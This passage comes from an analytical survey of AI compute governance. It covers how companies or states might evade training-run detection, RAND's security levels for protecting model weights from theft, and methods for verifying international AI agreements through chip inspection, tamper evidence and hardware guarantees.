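For chips outside the large clouds, Rahman recommends a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections. Another proposal is to register any cluster with more memory or more computing power than 16 H100s. This would stop evaders from using chips with unusually large memories, and Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half. But the cheapest configurations at 10^24 and 10^26 already use exactly 16 H100s per site, so the rule would not affect them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if a memory rule isn't enough, and acknowledges that this would make monitoring more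 intrusive.

### Who would do this

A careless owner would not split a training run across many sites, because doing so takes deliberate engineering. The closest accidental case is a developer that moves a run between providers and loses count of the total compute, which would be easy to catch by pooling the providers' records.

A company might split up a training run to avoid regulation if the loss in efficiency is small compared with what it gains. Splitting a run into sequential jobs on rented chips costs so little that a company could be tempted whenever providers don't compare records. Spreading the work over tiny sites is much less attractive. Nobody would buy $3.8 billion of scattered hardware to avoid SB 53's penalties, which are at most $1 million. Even for a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman finds that the scattered version costs about three times as much as a single cluster. A company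 also usually wants to sell its model, and people would ask how a capable model was trained if no run had been declared. A ban on large runs would change the calculation, because the company could no longer train the same model legally.

A state with its own data centres seldom needs to hide a training run by spreading it across many sites, since it can exempt itself from its own rules. The exception is a state that wants to cheat on a treaty limiting training. It could keep its staff quiet more easily than a company could, and Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against non-state evaders but weak against states.

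Large developers and governments also have reasons other than avoiding detection to spread out training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites drawing 10 gigawatts in total, more than any one place could easily supply. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) proposes that European countries combine their sites to train leading models. Each site in such a run would still be enormous, so a regulator could find it as easily as any other large data centre.

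### Whether this ends compute governance

*It's just distributed computing: Rethinking AI governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, and that governing it would mean governing chips, networks, data and software everywhere. Mueller concludes that this would amount to "total control of distributed computing" and proposes regulating particular uses instead. The argument doesn't depend on low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, but they appear to strengthen it. Ansari calls Mueller's argument the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

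Kryś and colleagues reply that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing the number they need. Rahman's figures support this, since scattered sites need more chips than a single cluster. The 75,000 H100s in the 10^26 run are about 0.5% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. Export controls and chip registers would therefore still restrict such a run, even if nobody could find the sites from the air. Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement in distributed training themselves. A rule about the largest runs only has to cover specialised chips, although Mueller is right that controlling every use of AI would require controlling most computing.

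This reply is convincing if the aim is to govern whichever models are most advanced. It is weaker if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in two years, and an evader could train it at two sites for $1.6 million instead of at 34 sites for $31 million. This evader would need 32 H100s, and a chip register that was 99.9% complete would still miss the equivalent of more than 15,000. Catching such a small project would require control much closer to the total control that Mueller describes.

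## Protecting model weights from theft

A project that can't get enough chips to train a leading model could steal one instead. It would then need only enough chips to run the model, which takes far fewer than training it.

When the threat is theft of model weights, the owner of the machines is the defender and wants the security features to work, so a feature that would fail against a hostile owner may be good enough. But the thief has to succeed only once, because stolen weights can be copied any number of times for almost nothing, whereas unlocking an AI chip gives an attacker only that chip.

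Writers on weight security name their attacker more often than writers on chips do, largely because of the levels that RAND published in 2024.

### How RAND set its levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The report includes a method if RAND found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for uses that were never made public.

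The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each of RAND's attacker categories, OC1 to OC5, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. A developer who wants to stop a given category needs a defence against every method that scored above 1 for that category. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for state agencies, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

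The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The evidence is therefore weakest for judgments about the highest levels.

Each level includes everything required by the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
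|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Regular software updates, multifactor login, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four layers |
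| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best agencies (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, while someone could only "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system thwarts most of them. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company that promises SL2 isn't promising to stop a disgruntled engineer, even though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

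In 2024, RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It said nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the missing measures might take five years, until 2029.

These levels mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that security will be much harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A government that can send soldiers into the data centre has physical access, so it has little need to hack.

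### Fewer people, protected keys and isolated networks

If each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of giving in to a bribe or a threat, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people gives in during a year is 63%. With 30 people, it is 3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can narrow the disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, since many of them don't need to copy it.

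In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for the top security level. It would require two people to approve critical operations on protected models. A spy agency would then have to recruit both of them, or recruit one and deceive the other.

Keys held in hardware protect the weights from an intruder who has already broken into the server. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the AI chip, and are decrypted only inside the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the commercial version of this idea, was the next step for weight security. The cheap attacks of 2025 on CPU memory require fitting a circuit board inside the server. They are less of a problem here than in chip governance because a hacker abroad can't do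 that, though an intelligence agency can if it recruits a technician.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this standard, because they still rely on the CPU for part of their isolation. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data, much as a series of permitted commands was once used to extract keys from the IBM 4758.

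Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The experts want engineers to develop the module, so an AI developer can't count on it yet.

An isolated network has no outside connection, so an attacker needs a person, a device or a supplier to carry the attack in. RAND cites Stuxnet as an example, malicious software that reached Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers. Isolation also works much better for training and internal research than for a product, because customers need a connection to send questions and get answers.

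### A cap on outgoing data

The size of model weights helps protect them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or read them out over the telephone. Developers can take advantage of this by installing hardware that limits how much data leaves the machines holding the weights.

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes, which is a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the whole model out would take 200 days. On RAND's scale, an OC1 attacker has only days and an OC2 attacker has weeks, so both would fail. An OC3 group with several months might just manage it. A state agency has a year or more, so the cap alone would not stop it.

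However, the cap gives the defender 200 days to notice the theft. If the chance of noticing is 1% each day, the thief has only a 13% chance of finishing undetected. Compressing the weights first, by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, would cut the copying to 50 days and raise the chance of success to about 60%, although the stolen model would probably be somewhat worse. Going more slowly may not help. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying the uncompressed weights would take 2,000 days, and even if this reduced the daily risk to 0.1%, the chance of finishing undetected would still be 13%.

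A patient insider who knows which traffic nobody examines might face a daily detection risk of only 0.01%, and would then have a 98% chance of lasting 200 days. An insider who can carry a storage drive out of the building avoids the cap, so RAND's higher levels also ban personal devices near the machines and require inspections.

The cap also has to leave room for the model's legitimate output. At about 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), 10 gigabytes a day is 2.5 billion tokens, which is plenty for a research group but perhaps too little for a popular product. If a public service had to send out a terabyte a day, a thief using the same allowance could take the model in two days. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method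 works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. They suggest reducing that output by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them.

Extra copies of the model weaken limits on outgoing data. If a developer kept the model in 100 clusters, each with its own 10-gigabyte cap, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and finish in two days. The limits therefore work best alongside SL3's rule that weights stay in a few central places.

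A strict cap would also make it very hard to spread training across distant sites. Even if a developer could compress this model's updates 146-fold, as in the training of Covenant-72B, each update would be almost 14 gigabytes and take about 33 hours to send. In the INTELLECT-1 run, updates were 38 minutes apart. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules.

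### Where SL5 stands in 2026

The SL5 Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The target date roughly matches RAND's five years. The first draft focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings modelled on the US government's rooms for secret intelligence, and chips with security features that manufacturers have not yet designed. According to MATS, a research training programme, the group is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with developers.

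Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with, or whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a top intelligence agency.

The highest security level anyone has defined assumes an attacker that RAND calls OC5, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study that defined OC5, said in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that top states can spend billions and combine digital, physical and insider attacks. A state that spent $5 billion attacking one developer would therefore exceed that level's threat model.

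RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that developers can already use proven technologies to build facilities that protect models from advanced state attackers. This task is narrower than the one considered in 2024, so the conclusion is not a clear reversal of the earlier verdict. The data centres would run finished models, and RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. Their defences include data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Training a new model behind such defences, or serving the general public, is harder. RAND's conclusion is also mainly about what engineers can build. The best evidence that such a facility keeps states out would be a skilled team's failure to break in during a long attack.

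Official standards are less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US standards agency, analyses threats and makes basic recommendations. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, so specialists are still working out what SL3, two levels below the top, should require.

### Whom the developers defend against

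Developers' public promises have mostly stopped well short of SL5. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, which were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. The protections included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to weights.

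Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, criticised the other two leading developers. Google DeepMind planned to use SL2, which does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Because OpenAI named no attacker, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its security promise.

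These commitments all date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the companies do at the end of 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, have since contributed to the SL5 draft. Their contributions show interest, but they did not necessarily endorse the draft, and helping to write a standard doesn't commit a company to meeting it.

Nevo gives two reasons for the gap. A developer bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its model, and a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. A company may therefore plan only for attackers it can afford to defend against. That is reasonable when protecting a trade secret, but less so when protecting a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people.

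### Break-ins and leaks that miss the weights

A break-in at a developer may reveal little about how well it protects its weights. For example, a small group of hackers might get into the developer's office network within a day, through another company's software, and copy staff records but no weights.

The method would be one of the supply-chain attacks on RAND's list, and judged only by the time spent, the group would fit OC1. The break-in would show that an ordinary attacker could get into the office network, but it would be weaker evidence about the security of the weights. The developer might have separated the weights from the office network well, or the hackers might never have looked for them. A day is also too short to test a defence that relies on slowing a thief down for months.

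An insider could also do serious damage without copying the weights, for example by hiding a microphone in a meeting room to record conversations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on an important training method in a brief conversation or by showing a screen. A cap of 10 gigabytes a day would not protect a secret that fits on one page. A developer could therefore reach SL5 for its weights and still lose the knowledge that a rival needs to train a similar model, although the rival would have to pay for the training.

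### The case against aiming for SL5

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. Others expected the SL3 measures to be enough against any attacker. Both groups would consider much of the spending on SL5 wasted, and Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Researchers would also work more slowly on an isolated network, where each new program that touches the weights must be tested and signed before it can run. A company that accepted these costs and delays while its competitors did not could lose its lead, and attackers would then have more reason to steal a competitor's model.

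A defence can be worth having even if the best state agency could defeat it, although the objection is convincing if the goal is to make theft impossible. RAND estimates that leading state agencies can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but top-priority ones only rarely. If each standard operation against a developer has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. If better security forces the state to use a top-priority operation instead, it will probably make fewer attempts, and will have to give up some other target each time.

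Slowing a theft also makes the stolen weights less valuable. If the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a rival could train an equally good model with about 55% of the original computation by the end of a 200-day theft, and with a third of it after a year.

An attacker may need fewer resources to overcome a defence than it first appears, though. RAND points out that states stockpile unpublished software flaws and use them in many operations, so an agency that already has a suitable flaw risks little more than having it discovered and fixed. AI is also making new flaws easier to find.

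Governments can also deter theft. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority, ahead of any technical defence. If a state expected consequences for stealing or sabotaging a model, it could begin to care about being caught, even if it hadn't before.

To address the worry about speed, Nevo proposes that the government pay now for the tools, test buildings and pilot projects needed for SL5, and that developers or agencies use them only if a model becomes important enough. This seems a sensible compromise, since nobody can put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months. The risk is that a developer may recognise a model's importance only after keeping it at SL2 or SL3 for some time, and improving security then would not recover weights that somebody had already copied.

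RAND advises most developers to begin with the lower security levels and put mature versions of one level in place before spending heavily on the next, while starting early on anything that takes years. If a company has left stray copies of its weights on a researcher's server, an isolated data centre elsewhere won't protect them. A thief of quite modest ability can exploit this kind of carelessness by the owner.

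### Open-weight models

As RAND notes, securing particular copies of the weights has no value once a developer publishes them for anyone to download, and publication can't be reversed. A leak has the same effect, and RAND counted at least one by 2024, arguably two, involving a model that was among the most capable of its time. A developer that plans to publish a model in six months needs to keep its weights secret only until then, so a 200-day cap would be enough even against a patient thief. But before release, while it can still choose which attackers to keep out, the developer has to decide whether publishing the model would be dangerous.

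## Verification between states

When one state checks whether another is keeping an agreement on AI, the suspect is the owner of the machines, who in weight security is the defender. Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size, and each wants to inspect the other's data centres. Each government controls its own sites, staff and hardware, and may have its own chip laboratories. It can also run an intelligence service and imprison a technician who talks to inspectors. This is the hardest attacker to defend against, because no company or foreign spy agency has as much power over a data centre.

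Even such a state has to hide its cheating, because it joined the agreement to get something, usually the other side's restraint, and may lose that if inspectors catch it. The need for secrecy rules out many attacks it could otherwise carry out easily. It can't simply lock the inspectors out either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the other side could treat a refusal as a sign of a violation.

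### The case for tamper evidence

Nobody has shown that an AI chip can resist an attack by a state laboratory. A chip that shows traces of an attack should be easier to build, and CNAS suggested in 2024 that such a chip could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. For example, each chip might keep a record of its work behind a tamper-evident seal. A state could break the seal and falsify the record, but it would risk detection because it wouldn't know which chips the inspectors would examine next.

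Ansari recommends the same standard for treaties, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors account for declared material, visit sites, use cameras and satellite images, and take environmental samples. They can make it likely that other governments will find out if a government diverts uranium, though they can't physically stop it. The analogy has some basis, because AI chips and nuclear material both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come from a small number of suppliers.

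Ansari also lists ways the nuclear analogy fails. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, whereas a smuggled chip gives off nothing unusual. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. The IAEA depends on the consent of its members and can't enforce the rules itself. Unlike uranium, model weights can also be copied.

Another difference is that a chip's physical state reveals little about its purpose. An inspector who measures how far a country has enriched its uranium learns something about how that uranium could be used. An AI chip is physically the same whether it runs a hospital's model or trains a forbidden one, so inspectors have to check what the chip does as well as where it is.

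*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no test for harmful behaviour equivalent to the neutron measurements that inspectors used to tell missile types apart under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Experts on both sides could check those measurements. The lack of such a test is a serious problem for a treaty about what models can do, but it matters less for one that limits computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity.

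### How many chips to inspect

If a state has tampered with a fraction *f* of its declared chips and inspectors examine *n* chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one tampered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The table is for a state that has declared a million chips. With 300 inspections, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip is 95% if the state has tampered with 1% of its chips, but only 26% if it has tampered with 0.1%. Whether 26% is good enough depends on how many tampered chips the state would need for a serious violation.

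| Tampered chips | Share of the total | Chance of finding one in 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 32 | 0.0032% | 1% | About 90,000 |

If the agreement bans training runs above 10^25 operations, 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in about two weeks, and 1,000 could reach it in about five months. A hundred would take about four years, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on finding 1,000 or more tampered chips. But if the limit is 10^24 operations, as MIRI researchers have proposed, 32 chips could reach it within two years. Inspectors would then have to examine about a tenth of the country's chips to be reasonably sure of finding one of the 32.

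The number of inspections also depends on how many chips the state has. If it has ten million, 10,000 tampered chips are 0.1% of the total, so inspectors would have to do 3,000 inspections instead of 300.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden training run. Larger runs need fewer samples because they leave evidence on more chips. Shavit concludes that an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 operations or more. Missing a run less than twice the permitted size might not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra computation.

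Timing can matter as much as the number of inspections. If inspectors examine 300 chips every month, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips within five months. But a state that tampered with 10,000 chips just after a visit could finish its training run before the next visit. The inspectors would probably find the broken seals, but only after the state had trained the model.

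The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise tampering whenever they see it. If a state laboratory could disguise half its broken seals, the 95% chance would fall to 78%. Inspectors must also choose the chips themselves from a complete list, because sampling declared chips can't reveal any that the state has hidden.

### When a state leaves openly

A government can also announce that it is leaving the agreement, send the inspectors home and break every seal. Tamper evidence doesn't help in this case, because the government has already admitted what broken seals would reveal. The threat then depends on how much the government can gain before other states respond.

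With 100,000 H100s, a state could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A state that diverts civilian nuclear material may still have to enrich it and build a weapon, but a state with a working data centre only has to load a different program. It could gain even sooner by taking a model it has already trained and using it in ways the agreement forbids.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about data centres under inspection. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that monitored sites should remain controllable, because as a last resort someone could cut a whole facility's power from one place. They considered only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. Their conclusion is reasonable while the government cooperates, but a government that has left the agreement can order its police to stop anyone from cutting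 the power.

The speed of a breach also affects whether a state would want to leave. Petrie and colleagues modelled this choice in 2025 and found that an agreement could be stable under three conditions:

- Other states notice a breach soon enough that the state breaking the agreement has at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race.
- The participants think that developing AI without coordination carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.
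- They value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A simplified calculation gives a similar result. It assumes that staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the state has a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so it has almost no reason to prefer either choice. If a slow response raised its chance of winning to 95%, leaving would be worth 1.28. If a fast response cut that chance to 50%, leaving would be worth only 0.68. These figures are guesses about what governments believe, but they show why a treaty needs a prepared response as well as inspections.

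### How FlexHEG would work

Petrie and colleagues want hardware that would hold even against a state that has stopped hiding. Their design, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees or FlexHEG, would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure.
2. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
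3. The guarantee processor signs statements about the chip's work, for example that a training run used fewer than an agreed number of operations. Encryption keeps the model and the exact figures private.
4. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their records into one statement about the whole run.
5. If the states have agreed to automatic enforcement, the guarantee processor also blocks work that breaks the rules. Changing the rules requires signatures from an agreed group of states.
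6. If sensors detect someone breaking in, a separate circuit erases the secrets, including the signing key. It can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

The fuses and the automatic rules are optional, but they matter a lot when a state openly leaves the agreement. Erasing the key is enough to expose a covert attacker, because the chip can no longer sign valid statements and inspectors will ask why. An overt attacker doesn't need valid statements and may still be able to use the chip, unless the fuses have destroyed it.

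If the enclosure held, leaving the agreement would take a state much longer than two weeks, because it would need new chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state with its own chip factories could leave gradually this way. Other states would have more time to respond, but they couldn't bind such a state permanently.

Nobody has built this version yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but warn that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and on how complex the rules can be. The first systems might combine existing confidential computing features with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor, and use locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras for physical protection. These could work against a state acting covertly if inspectors visit regularly, but would do little to stop a government that had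 seized the building. The claim that FlexHEG is feasible therefore applies to these early variants, and the aim of resisting states depends on a later one that could take several years to develop.

### Distrust in both directions

The inspected state has reason to worry that a monitoring device in its data centre might copy its models or contain a hidden way to disable its chips in a crisis. The FlexHEG design would keep the tamper alarm separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set off the alarm remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both sides use the same simple, open designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit how much data each one can send. Officials from the inspected state could also accompany the inspectors, as they do in nuclear arms control.

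Inspectors must also consider changes made before anyone applied a seal. If a state altered a chip's design, or changed its circuits at the factory, the chip could misreport its work while every seal stayed intact. Ansari warned that one such change can affect a whole production run.

If every chip in a run has the same hidden circuit, any chip that inspectors sample will contain it, but recognising the circuit is much harder than obtaining the chip. Inspectors can remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the published design. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining open hardware designs with imaging in this way, so that users of a trusted execution environment wouldn't have to trust its manufacturer.

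Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, inspectors could grind down 100 copies at once, each to a different layer, which would destroy about $3 million of H100s. This method would reveal a change present in every copy but could easily miss one made to only a few chips. Inspectors could reduce the work by examining only the security circuits, but they would also have to confirm that those circuits control the rest of the chip.

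Even then, imaging may not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single check on design or manufacture gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable attacker. An attacker could alter the chemical impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, or swap in a different piece of silicon during packaging. Nobody can repair such changes once the chips are in use.

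Another approach divides control of the equipment so that each side can guard against what it fears. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes small "trusted clusters" for checking a state's declared work. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they could trust the results. The inspected state would control the outer room and everything that left it, so it could ensure that only a verdict got out.

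Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on the network links of a whole data centre and contains no processor that both sides must trust. It computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the data that enters or leaves, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the inspected state a copy of the same signal, so the state can confirm that nothing else gets out. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the state must produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work generated that data. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a state that misreports 0.1% of its records.

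The device is meant to stop a state from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work. A state could still hide information in a model's ordinary answers, because small rounding differences between runs leave some freedom in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would remove most of that freedom. The state could also send about a kilobit a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. That is too slow to send out a model, but enough to send a page of text in about two weeks.

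The researchers have not yet tested the full device, and it is secure only if there is no other way to communicate with the data centre. Inspectors would have to monitor the site for hidden cables and radio links, so the design helps only against a state that lets inspectors in.

### Combining imperfect checks

Since each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers that could catch different kinds of cheating: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper assumes an unusually strong attacker, in which the chip designer, manufacturer, data-centre operator and user may all be working together for the government.

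If three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting the same violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. But a government that intimidates its staff could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the real figure might be much lower. Secrecy is also easier with fewer people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, but the paper points out that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

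Extra layers also help only if they cover the violation that the state chooses. If inspectors had a 99% chance of detecting misuse of a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a rational state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that a state could probably still get round the chip and sensor layers until researchers made substantial progress.

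The recent proposals assume somewhat different states, and each depends on a condition that a state might be able to break.

| Proposal | What the state does | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | Hides violations with help from chip makers and operators | Violations need thousands of chips for months |
| Petrie and colleagues (2025) | Attacks the hardware, perhaps openly | The enclosure withstands a state laboratory |
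| Ansari (2026) | Attacks its own chips in secret | Attacks leave evidence that inspectors can find |
| Cankaya and colleagues (2026) | Secretly sends out the results of undeclared work | The data centre has no hidden connection |
| Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) | Misuses monitored chips or hides others | Inspectors keep their access, and violations need large sites |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It includes only large sites and uses public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. They could also track new chips from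 the factory, which would leave only existing chips to find.

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would draw about a tenth of the power that satellites can reliably detect, yet it could reach 10^25 operations in about five months. Spreading the chips over several buildings would make them even harder to detect. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies to find a site of that size. The IAEA has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, but these agencies may find little evidence if a state keeps its project small and its staff loyal.

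## Governance features as a weakness for outsiders to exploit

If a licence check can disable smuggled chips, an attacker could also use it to disable a lawful owner's chips, such as a hospital's. The attacker might be a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or the authority that issues the licences.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security traditionally protected users from outsiders, whereas governance mechanisms treat the users as possible attackers. A designer who concentrates on the users can make the threat from outsiders worse.

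Outsiders could exploit Petrie's embedded off-switches, the thousands of small circuits that halt a chip without a current licence. A chip's owner has to defeat most of the circuits to unlock it, but someone who only wants to stop the chip may have to break just one, because a fault in any part can spoil the whole calculation. If each of 10,000 circuits had a one-in-a-million chance of failing by accident in a year, about 1% of chips would fail that year, or 1,000 in a cluster of 100,000. A designer could let chips work around a failed circuit, but that would also help people trying to unlock them.

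One goal of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is to prevent anyone from using the circuits to block lawful work, leak data or alter results. But both attackers it describes want to unlock chips. It recommends protections for the keys and the licensing service without specifying who might attack them or with what resources, so a reader can't judge whether those protections are enough.

### What an outsider could attack

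A thief who stole the authority's licence key could unlock every chip that accepts it. This would mainly hurt the regulator, because lawful owners' chips would keep working. The manufacturer's firmware key is more dangerous to owners. An intruder who had already broken into a server could use it to install altered firmware that the chip would accept as genuine, then copy data or sabotage work. Chips with signed firmware carry this risk even without governance features, but a regulator with the power to demand updates would be one more party able to misuse the key.

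Destroying every copy of the licence key would do more damage than stealing it. If a million chips depended on that key, $30 billion of hardware would stop working permanently once the current licences ran out. A criminal group could demand a ransom for the key, and a hostile state might prefer to destroy it.

An attacker could also block the licence server without touching the keys, for example by flooding it with traffic. If a million chips had 30-day licences that expired at evenly spaced times, about 33,000 would stop each day. If the licences were instead topped up daily, every chip would have about a month left when the attack began, which should be enough time for the authority to restore the service after ordinary flooding. But an attacker who could also cut a data centre's power wouldn't have to wait, because in the off-switch design a restart erases a chip's remaining allowance.

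Blocking a location service does less harm than blocking a licensing service. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood the landmark servers that time a chip's replies, or tamper with their clocks. An honest owner's chips might then seem to be missing or in the wrong country, and the owner would have to deal with investigators, but the chips would keep working. However, if regulators refused licences to chips that failed a location check, anyone who could delay network traffic could stop chips from working.

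A monitoring channel could also help spies. Tech Policy Press argues that tracking could end up broadcasting sensitive locations, and CSIS reports that critics worry chips "calling home" would give attackers a new way in. Revealing a location could do great harm to a military or intelligence site, but little to a large commercial data centre, whose location is usually public.

The licensing authority could misuse the mechanism without breaking into it, by refusing licences to a political opponent's company or approving them so slowly that the company fell behind. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use badly designed mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

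### One key or a hundred

To guard against key theft, Petrie proposed using separate keys for different batches of chips and requiring a quorum of several parties to approve each use of a key. The table compares these remedies with a single key for a million chips. It assumes hypothetical, independent risks for each key holder: a 1% chance per year that its key or share is stolen, a 1% chance per year that it is destroyed, and a 1% chance that the holder is out of reach at any given time.

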